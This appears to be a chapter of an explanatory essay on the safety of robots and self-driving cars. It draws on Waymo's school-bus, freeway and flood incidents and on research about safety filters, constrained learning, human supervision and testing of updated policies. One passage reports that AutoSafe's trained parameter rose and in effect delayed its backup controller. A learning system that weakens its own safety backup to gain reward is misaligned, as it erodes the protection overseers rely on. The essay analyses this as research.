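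Most of the later evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 violations the district had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating for about eight hours of each school day, when children travel to and from school.

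According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district complained that five violations had happened after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, three days before the district wrote its complaint, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. The violations are therefore weaker evidence against the hotfix than they seem, but Waymo's assurance was premature.

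In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for further tests. The four-hour session used two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Recordings from such a session could help a network recognise the lights and stop arms of more kinds of bus. They would be less useful for teaching a car how to behave in traffic, where other drivers may be passing the bus or waiting behind the car. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said Waymo committed another two or three violations afterwards.

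On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to formally review whether a recall had fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA is trying to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not concluded that the hotfix failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

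If that is accurate, something has worked. Waymo linked 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025, to the original fault. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 14 million miles in that period, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. By the rule of three, about 3.6 million miles without a citation would be enough to show that the rate had fallen. The fleet drives that far in less than two weeks, and there were many more school weeks than that between March and November, even excluding the summer holidays.

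But a lack of citations doesn't show that the cars learned to handle school buses. Waymo could have got the same result by routing its cars away from them. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that most reports came from Austin because of its bus cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people witnessing the violations.

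### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the violations cover different dates and kinds of event. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) and Education Week (2026) give two more totals for Austin.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault | NHTSA |
| 24 November 2025 | 19 | Incidents in Austin | Topka |
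| 6 January 2026 | 20 | Incidents in Austin | Campus Safety |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Incidents in Austin | School Transportation News |
| 23 January 2026 | 23 | Incidents in Austin | Education Week |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's query | Bot Mutiny |

The dates explain most of the rise from 19 to 24, but not why a later total is one lower. Reports that appeared with the 2026 query, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), give 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. They seem to repeat the Austin figure from a year earlier.

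The gap between 12 and 19 may matter more. Some of the other seven incidents may not have led to a citation, or Waymo may have attributed them to a different cause. A hotfix for one fault might not prevent violations with another cause, although Waymo's release included other improvements around school buses.

Austin's totals also can't explain NHTSA's finding, because they rose by only about five after the hotfix, far short of a majority of 24. NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents, perhaps including later ones or some in other cities. It has kept its totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the rate of violations changed.

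### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published its preliminary findings on one of the later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car and the car behind it then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

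The car stopped before any human driver did, so this wasn't simply a failure to learn to stop for school buses. Its perception was at least good enough to identify a possible school bus. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the car had failed to recognise the flashing lights or sends this question even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

The human advice was wrong, and the NTSB has not explained why. The worker may have had a poor view, or may have looked at an image taken at a moment when the flashing lights were dark. Waymo could reduce such mistakes with better video or clearer instructions, without retraining the car.

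The car's design also let one person's answer send it past two extended stop arms. A more cautious design could have required a second opinion, or kept the car waiting until its own sensors showed that the arms had folded in. That would sometimes delay traffic unnecessarily, but the delay would end when the bus left.

The incident provides little evidence about whether the November hotfix worked. The hotfix was for cars that wrongly classified themselves as being in a bus's way, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened here. The incidents NHTSA counted after the fix may have had several different causes. That is one reason we can't tell whether the original fault came back just because most of the incidents happened after 17 November.

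A network could also learn the wrong lesson from a recording of this incident. If Waymo used remote workers' answers as training labels, the recording would be mislabeled as showing a school bus without active signals. A network trained to copy the surrounding drivers would do no better, since five of them passed the bus. Waymo has not published whether it trains on remote workers' answers, or who checks them.

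### Freeway cones

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes better indicates how widely a fix can apply, because the company made several changes and related mistakes followed each one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also filed, describes the first events. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars notice and respond to closures better. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

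Waymo said the cars behaved this way because some failed to recognise the construction zone and some prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of it. Its June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November the company updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often, according to the new recall notice (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates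 this to 5 November, but the recall notice is the better source. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway trips nationwide. Its recall of 4,488 vehicles still had no final remedy at the end of the month.

Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, so the June update may have prevented many mistakes. The incidents also differ. A ramp sign, a row of cones and an unexpected closure look very different on camera, though a human driver would understand that all of them mean "keep out". The updates evidently didn't train the cars to follow that general rule reliably.

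The mistakes also came in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, all seven May events happened on one day, and three events happened on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones. Seven recordings of one lane closure contain much less information than recordings of seven different closures, and a company that treats them as independent examples will overestimate how much it has learned. A fleet makes rare events easier to collect, but many of its recordings may show the same few events.

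Waymo issued another recall on the same day, this one for how its cars respond to officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A driver who loses sight of an officer has to remember the last instruction, and training on camera images of lane closures or parked buses would do little to teach that. Waymo completed this update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

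### Floods and the limits on where cars may go

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. As a first remedy, Waymo restricted service the same day in weather and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads, partly by changing the cars' maps. In the notation for the grades of learning, a map change alters the memory m but not the weights w.

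A restriction like this takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on a network learning the right behavior. But it works only if Waymo can predict where the water will be, and the car itself handles floods no better than before. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. A Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Another Waymo car was disabled at a different flooded junction. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at about 11 a.m. Before the next storms, Waymo paused all its San Francisco service from 4 a.m.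 on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

The car on Oak Street made roughly the opposite mistake to the car in April. Stopping is much safer than driving into deep water, but it can still block an ambulance or a line of people trying to leave. Both cars apparently detected the water, but they couldn't judge well whether they could get through or where else to go. The street, the speed and possibly the software were different, so we can't tell from these two events whether Waymo's cars had become more cautious in between. The November pauses show that Waymo still relied on taking its cars off the road in a serious flood, seven months after the recall.

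### Events made to order

A company can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a network that generates driving scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge range of videos to produce scenes that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained the model further to produce camera images and the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo's example scenes included a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded residential street.

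DayDreamer's world model learned only from its own robot's experience. The Waymo World Model can also use what Genie 3 learned from other people's videos, so it can generate events that no Waymo car has recorded. Engineers can describe the weather or time of day in words, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or change what the Waymo car does. They could turn one recording of a stopped school bus into versions at dusk, in rain, with a different bus, or with a child who runs out late. Waymo can use such scenes to train or test the driving model.

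The network learned what events look like, and may get their physics wrong. How much this matters depends on what the car has to learn. A car can learn to stay out of a row of cones, or to wait for a school bus, from scenes that simulate tyre grip inaccurately, because the right decision doesn't depend on grip. For these tasks, it is more important to simulate people well, including the driver who passes the bus and the remote worker who gives the wrong answer.

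Physics matters much more for floods. Depth determines whether a car can get through, and it is hard to judge from the surface of muddy water. A generated scene may look convincing even if its water has no consistent depth. If engineers label some of these scenes as passable, the driving model may learn to judge depth from visual details that the generator invented. They could avoid this by training the car to stop at all standing water, but that would produce more blocked lanes like the one on Oak Street.

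Lidar adds a problem because still water can reflect the laser away from the sensor, leaving a gap in the readings. Genie 3 learned from video, so the lidar behaviour has to come from Waymo's own recordings, and Waymo has few of deep floods because its cars are supposed to avoid them. Waymo therefore has the least real data for checking the simulator on the events where simulation is most needed.

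Engineers can still test a simulator against the events they do have. They could recreate the April flood, run the software the car was using that day, and see whether the simulated car also slows down and keeps going. If it stopped, they would have reason to distrust the simulation. They could also drive real cars into shallow water of known depth on a closed course and compare the sensor readings with the simulator's. Paoletto (2026) mentions in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo already uses closed courses when it expands to new places. Waymo's announcement showed what the model can generate, but not that training on generated floods makes cars handle real ones better.

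Even a perfect simulator would help only with events that somebody thinks to simulate. A simulation of an ordinary school-bus stop, with the August software in the waiting car, might have revealed the fault before the release. It isn't public whether Waymo ran such a test.

### The failures and the overall crash record

These failures don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company's chief safety officer claims a twelvefold reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but they measure harm, while most of the failures in this section were violations without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus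 or closed-lane cases.

The good record also can't show that passing school buses is harmless. The total number of serious crashes could fall by 95% while one rare kind became more common, because the rare kind makes up so little of it. By the rule of three, 24 violations without a collision are still consistent with a collision in up to about one in eight violations.

It is unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its update had made its cars better than people in these situations, but Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Hafezizadeh puts illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's cars made 24 in roughly the same time. They would match human drivers if they made up about 0.7% of the traffic that meets school buses. If their share was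 much smaller, as Koopman's estimate implies, they did worse. Waymo could largely settle this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet.

Koopman also argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, the miles driven before then were poor evidence about them, because the cars were running different software. Waymo's recall report supports this, since it traces the fault to the August release. NHTSA notes that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release. Those miles are still good evidence about behaviour the update didn't change, but the crash record can't show which behaviour that was.

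Waymo could have kept its cars off Austin's roads during school travel hours, as the district asked, until the fix was shown to work. It didn't have to accept a few rare failures to keep the reduction in crashes elsewhere and at other times. Some passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often, according to Waymo's figures. But Waymo does sometimes accept that tradeoff, since it has restricted its cars in floods and on freeways while it worked on a remedy.

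## Learning by trial where mistakes cannot be undone

Waymo changes its software away from the road and installs it when it thinks the cars are ready. Robots like AGIBOT's experiment while they work. A short argument suggests that such robots must do some lasting damage:

1. Learning by trial means taking some actions whose results the learner doesn't know.
2. Some of those actions cause harm.
3. Nobody can reset physical harm the way a programmer resets a simulation.
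4. Learning by trial in the physical world therefore causes some harm that nobody can undo.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without outside help or prior knowledge.

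Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result. Their learner is certain to end up acting optimally from wherever it finds itself, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, but it has to keep trying everything. Unless near-perfect rewards are available forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the learner to cause. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner either destroys itself or loses the ability to, which the researchers call incapacitation.

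No real robot has to meet that standard. A robot that folds shirts can stop experimenting once it folds them well enough, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will cause a disaster. But the theorem does show that exploring until you are sure is a bad rule for a machine that can break things.

### Ways around the argument

The third premise doesn't apply to practice in simulation, because a simulated injury hurts nobody. But a robot's first day in the real world is another trial with partly unknown results. In the experiment Hughes reported, a simulation-trained robot triggered a safety stop in more than half of its trials because a table was 6 millimetres higher than expected.

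A robot can also learn from recorded data alone. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this setting, in which the learner receives a fixed set of recordings and never acts while it learns. This removes the risk from training, but risk remains in collecting the recordings and in using the finished policy, which may select an action that appears in none of them.

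Making only small changes to a competent policy weakens the first premise, because the results of a slightly different action are nearly known. Both the RL token method and LWD keep the policy close to a frozen original, which limits how far small changes can add up. This approach works where similar actions have similar results. Pushing a cup one centimetre further is harmless in the middle of a table, but at the edge it can make the cup fall.

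Engineers probably have most control over the second premise. If nothing fragile or living is within reach, most actions with unknown results do little harm. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its experiments safe with simple geometric rules and replays successful parts of a demonstration when it gets stuck.

The argument therefore holds for any robot that really experiments in the world, but it establishes very little about how much harm to expect. Its conclusion covers both a caged arm that drops two cartons while learning to stack them and a robot that scalds someone.

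### A budget for accidents

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to limit the amount of harm. Alongside the reward r, the designer defines a cost c, and the learner looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) assigns a cost of 1 to each safety violation, so the limit d is roughly the average number of violations the designer will tolerate. Under this limit, a higher reward can't make up for extra violations, as it can when a penalty is mixed into the reward.

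However, the limit applies to the average number of accidents per episode, so a fleet that runs many episodes can meet it and still have frequent accidents. Suppose the limit d is 0.01 accidents per episode. Sixteen robots that each run ten episodes an hour complete 160 episodes, so a policy exactly at the limit causes an average of 1.6 accidents an hour. The chance of at least one accident in any hour is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. If the fleet works 2,000 hours a year, keeping it to an average of one accident a year requires a limit of about three accidents per million episodes. By the rule of three, confirming that the policy meets this limit would take about three years without an accident or any change to the policy.

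Some versions are weaker still, because they discount costs as they do rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) uses this definition. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts for only about 0.007, so a policy that made the robot fall at step 500 of every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

The usual training method subtracts λc from the reward, where λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. The program raises λ while the average of c is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. It has to observe violations to set λ, so the robot has accidents before it learns to avoid them. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that its algorithm of this type ensures safety only once it has converged, not during learning.

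Other researchers want every policy used in training to respect the limit, and some methods start from a policy already known to do so. Even when a method guarantees "no constraint violation", a robot could have an accident during training. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, defines a "violation" as an episode whose expected cost exceeds the budget, and the actual cost can be higher than the expected cost.

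### How a safety filter decides when to take over

A safety filter checks individual actions instead of averages. It has to predict what each action will lead to, because an action that breaks no rule can still make an accident unavoidable, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains. For example, a robot driving quickly towards a wall may already be unable to brake in time.

The designer therefore works out the region from which recovery is possible. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at speed v towards a worker who is standing still, and its brakes reduce its speed by b every second. It can stop in time if its distance from the worker is at least

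v² / 2b.

At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. It is 1.3 metres from the worker, and its policy proposes to keep going at the same speed. The filter predicts that the robot would be 1.1 metres away a tenth of a second later, which is still inside the region, so it allows the action. The policy then proposes the same action again. This would leave the robot 0.9 metres away, too close to stop, so the filter rejects the action and a backup controller applies the brakes. The robot stops 10 centimetres from the worker.

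The robot never hits the worker if it starts inside the region, the filter passes only actions that keep it there, and the backup can always bring it to rest. This guarantee holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or halfway through an update, so filters suit a robot that is learning.

Safety filters differ in how they intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by when each leaves the policy's action unchanged. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) first searches for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed, and uses its backup only if the search fails. The robots also train with the filter on, so their policies learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

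### AutoSafe's gradual takeover

When a backup controller suddenly takes over, it protects the robot but can hinder its learning. The outcome then no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Two quite different unsafe proposals lead to the same result, so the data doesn't show which was worse.

AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, introduced in June 2026, brings the backup in gradually. The robot carries out a mixture of the policy's action a and the backup's action b:

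action = (1 − λ)a + λb, λ = (e^{p(1−Δ)} − 1) / (e^p − 1).

Δ is the safety margin, which runs from 1 well inside the recoverable region to 0 at its edge. λ is the backup's share of control, which rises from 0 to 1 as the margin shrinks, so the backup has full control at the edge. Mixing in the backup also reduces the random variation the policy uses to explore, so the robot experiments less as it nears the edge.

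The learner sets p, which determines how early the backup becomes involved. When only a tenth of the margin remains, the backup's share is about 85% if p is 1, the lowest permitted value, and about 8% if p is 25, the highest. The program trains p for reward along with the policy. In tests where the backup steered towards a different target from the task's target, p rose and the backup's share fell, so the learner was in effect delaying the backup. The cap on p and the fixed rule at the edge limit this delay.

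Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood sugar with insulin, flying a quadrotor drone to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. A violation meant breaking a limit on a quantity such as position, tilt or glucose level. The table gives the average number of violations over five runs.

| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
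|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Constrained learning with a price on violations | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Filter that corrects actions | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Filter that switches to a backup | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constrained learning did no better than an unprotected learner on the glucose task and worse on the others. It might improve with more training, since it has to learn from its violations. The filter that corrects actions might also score better if it were tuned for each system. Cao and colleagues did not do this, though they found the filter sensitive to its settings.

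The most informative comparison is with the switching filter, which used the same backup and recoverable region as AutoSafe. That filter was nearly perfect on three tasks, and it earned slightly more reward than AutoSafe on glucose. AutoSafe's clear advantage was on the quadrotor, where it scored 741 to the filter's 18. Gradual takeover seems to help a robot learn mainly when the backup would otherwise interrupt it often.

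The researchers also trained a real cart and pole, with a small onboard computer choosing actions 50 times a second. Over three runs, the cart improved while staying within its limits. This shows that the method works outside a simulator, although the worst possible accident in this test was a fallen pole.

### Twenty trips through a forest

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) reports a harder test, in which a four-legged robot learned to cross real woodland while walking through it, with no map and all the computing on board. The robot's system, CogRun, has a learning controller that acts 20 times a second and a backup with no learned parts that acts 200 times a second.

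The backup takes over if the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle, or if its body is more than 15 centimetres above or below its normal height of 30 centimetres. It returns control once the robot is back within those limits. This rule reacts to where the robot is and does not predict where an action will lead. It works only if the limits leave the backup enough room to recover.

The learner loses reward whenever the backup takes over. It also trains on recordings of what the backup did, and combines its own actions with a weighted average of the backup's actions in similar situations. Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three other learning systems that also have backups, over 20 consecutive trips each.

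| System | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The original table prints the last figure as "118/20", but nine failures leave 11 completed trips.

CogRun's lead is too large to dismiss as luck, although consecutive trips are not independent, and one good early lesson could have helped all the later ones. Twenty trips without a fall or collision are also consistent with a true fall-or-collision rate of up to about 15%. The results of the other three systems are just as important because they also have a backup meant to keep the robot safe, yet they fell or collided in nearly half of their trips in a real forest.

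### What the guarantee takes for granted

The warehouse robot's guarantee depends on a correct model of how the robot moves. If oil on the floor means the brakes slow the robot by only 1.5 metres per second every second, the filter still makes the same decisions, and the robot reaches the worker at about 0.8 metres per second.

The filter also depends on accurate sensors. If the distance sensor reads 20 centimetres too far, the robot starts braking at 0.9 metres and hits the worker at about 0.6 metres per second. If designers know the size of the error, they can allow for it by subtracting 20 centimetres from every reading. Zhou and colleagues cite a two-wheeled Segway whose filter allowed for limited camera errors in this way. Subtracting a margin doesn't help when a sensor fails completely, which becomes routine with enough robots. During the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*,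 a robot had a fault about every 22 minutes. In one case, a robot lost its connection to the motion sensor in its base.

Finally, the designer has to name the hazards in advance. If the filter checks only the distance to people, it will brake hard even when the robot is carrying an unsecured carton on top, and the carton may slide off and hit a worker. CogRun's one failure was of this kind, because neither the obstacle limit nor the height limit describes a dead zone, which is ground that the robot can reach but can't cross safely.

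More cautious assumptions help with the first two problems. A filter designed for oily floors would require 1.33 metres of stopping distance at the same speed. But it would interrupt the robot more often on dry floors, and the robot would learn less about working near people. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that many earlier tests used small or simple systems operating well within their limits, where caution has little effect on performance.

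A robot hand or a humanoid may be too complicated for its recoverable region to be calculated. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters for a hand in which a trained critic predicts how safe each action will be, and a trained fallback takes over when the predicted safety is too low. These filters can be very useful, but they rely on a network's prediction instead of a calculation, and the prediction may be wrong in situations missing from the network's training. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the same learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, one mistaken prediction can affect both decisions. They also recommend recording what the policy proposed as well as what the robot did, since frequent corrections can hide a dangerous policy. Updating the policy is another reason to recheck the filter.

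### When stopping is dangerous

A filter may not need to foresee every event if it can stop the machine whenever something looks wrong. When the wrist sensor on an arm bolted to the floor suddenly reads 80 newtons, stopping is a good response whether the cause is a trapped hand, a jammed carton or a broken sensor, provided the arm moves slowly enough to stop within a few centimetres. This argument is convincing for robots of this kind, which include most industrial arms.

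An emergency stop is a much less convincing safeguard for machines that have to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, which can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warns that the legs of the company's four-legged robot do not lock when the power goes off, so it can slide, roll or fall on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor. The standards body ISO has a committee draft of safety requirements for industrial robots that actively balance.

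Stopping whenever someone comes close would also keep many robots from doing their jobs. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* points out that mobile warehouse robots stay safe largely by keeping their distance, whereas humanoids are useful because they can touch things. A care robot, for example, could not help a patient out of bed if it froze on contact.

Other machines can stop safely, but only in some places and at some times. A drone that switches off its motors in flight falls. A robot that freezes while pouring from a kettle keeps pouring. A car that brakes on a railway crossing because its camera has failed stops on the tracks, when the safe response was to drive a few metres further.

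Designers can replace stopping with a better fallback. AutoSafe's backup keeps the quadrotor flying. The robot in *FAITH* (2026) tries to stay upright when pushed, but if the push is too hard, it stops trying to balance and falls in a way that protects its head and hands. The car's filter could keep it out of the crossing until there is room on the far side.

However, each of these fallbacks requires somebody to have thought of the situation. The filter has to be able to recognize a railway crossing and avoid stopping the car on one. Stopping was supposed to save designers from having to list hazards in advance, but they still have to list the places where stopping is dangerous.

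### How many robots one person can watch

Robots that learn at work therefore tend to have people watching them, as the 16 robots of Wang and colleagues did. A person can recognise dangers that nobody programmed the robot to detect, such as a kettle moving slowly towards the edge of a table. People are much less able to prevent fast accidents. If a supervisor takes one second to react, an arm moving at one metre per second will travel a metre first.

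A person who takes over from a robot may not succeed either. In the phone-packaging task that the 96 robots practised, six people operating the robot remotely succeeded in only 75% of their trials. Human helpers can also give wrong answers, as a remote worker did to a Waymo car in Austin.

Supervision also gets harder as the fleet grows. Suppose each robot needs help for 30 seconds in every ten minutes, at random times. If one person watches four robots and one of them needs help, there is about a 14% chance that another needs it too. With 16 robots the chance is about 54%, and in a fleet of 96, nearly five robots on average need help at any given moment. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that when robots learned from human corrections, adding more robots eventually stopped helping on two difficult tasks and worsened performance on a third task. The researchers suggest limited human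 attention as one possible cause.

Robots could reduce the load by asking for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner that consults a human mentor in unfamiliar situations can approach the mentor's performance, even when some mistakes are irreversible. As it does so, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed a learner with similar long-run guarantees that leaves exploration to a mentor.

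The proof assumes that the mentor answers before the robot acts, and that what the robot learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. It may also require an enormous amount of experience. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the guaranteed average loss per step after T steps shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For the 12 numbers that describe the body of CogRun's robot, halving this guaranteed loss takes about 67 million (2²⁶) times as many steps. This is a worst case, and a real robot might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

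A robot also has to recognise when it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect states they can't get out of, such as having pushed an object off the table, and then call for help. This greatly reduces the need for monitoring, but the call comes after the object has fallen, which would be too late to prevent harm if the object were a kettle.

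After its initial training, the 96-robot fleet learned without human corrections, which avoided the shortage of supervisors. At the start of that stage, its phone-packaging policy failed in about a fifth of tests. This was tolerable because a failed attempt would usually leave a charger in the wrong place. A fleet learning to lift patients could not start with the same failure rate, no matter how many people supervised it.

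## Testing and regulating a machine that keeps changing

Suppose a maker shows in tests that its patient-lifting robot has a low enough failure rate, then sells the robot to a hospital. If the robot keeps learning, it will soon differ from the one that was tested. Zhou and colleagues organise their chapter on safety around this problem. They ask which evidence is still valid after each change, and what somebody has to check before the robot moves again.

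### What a safety test covers

A safety test supports a claim about one version of a policy, in one body, under stated conditions. A robot arm's policy may have the same weights after a year, but tests done with new gripper pads provide little evidence of how the arm will behave with worn ones. Moving a robot can also invalidate the evidence. Zhou and colleagues describe Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a method that puts statistical limits on how well and how safely a policy will work outside the laboratory. Those limits hold only if the laboratory and the workplace present the same mix of situations, which is a strong assumption for a hospital ward at night.

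An update can undermine the evidence that a robot is safe even if it improves the robot's task score. Suppose an update raises a tea-making robot's success rate from 90% to 94%, but also makes it splash someone in 5 of every 1,000 episodes instead of 1. A test of 200 episodes will probably show the higher success rate, but has a 37% chance of including no splashes. Protecting old skills doesn't solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues cite simulations from 2026 in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safety.

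Some evidence remains valid after an update. The braking guarantee for the warehouse robot in the last section holds for any policy, so it still applies with new weights if the filter, brakes and sensors stay the same. But the parts can affect one another. Suppose the new network is larger, shares a computer with the filter, and delays the filter's check by a tenth of a second. The robot then brakes 20 centimetres later, as it did with the faulty distance sensor, and hits the worker even though nobody changed the filter. This is why Zhou and colleagues want testers to assess the policy, sensor processing, monitor and backup controller together.

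Monitors need rechecking too. SAFE, a detector that reads a vision-language-action model's internal signals, has a calibrated limit on false alarms during successful runs, but no guarantee that it will catch failures. If it gives more alarms after an update, an operator may be tempted to raise the threshold. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising it just to reduce interruptions can hide a decline in safety.

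### Three thousand episodes per version

By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 episodes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. The long tasks that Wang and colleagues used for LWD typically take three to five minutes. At four minutes per episode, testing one task would take 200 robot-hours, more than three times the roughly 60 hours of data the fleet collected in its whole online run. Testing all four long tasks would take about 800 robot-hours.

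A larger fleet finishes testing sooner but needs just as many robot-hours. Sixteen robots would need 12.5 hours for one task, and 96 robots, the largest fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, would need about two. If a fleet works around the clock and spends a tenth of its time on tests, 16 robots can test a new version about every five days, and 96 robots about every 21 hours. LWD would have to update far less often to test each version this thoroughly.

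Good policies often fail such a test. A policy with a true failure rate of one in 3,000 episodes is three times better than required, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,700 episodes, or 316 robot-hours, for the same confidence.

Testing more versions also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If a company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping that chance to 5% would take about 6,000 episodes per version.

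Zhou and colleagues distinguish this statistical risk from the physical risk of learning, which also adds up. If δₖ is a valid upper limit on the chance of a safety violation in round k, then

Pr(any violation in K rounds) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K.

If the risk is limited to 1% per round, the total risk over 20 rounds could be up to 20%. That total includes the risk from rejected trials and from the resets between attempts.

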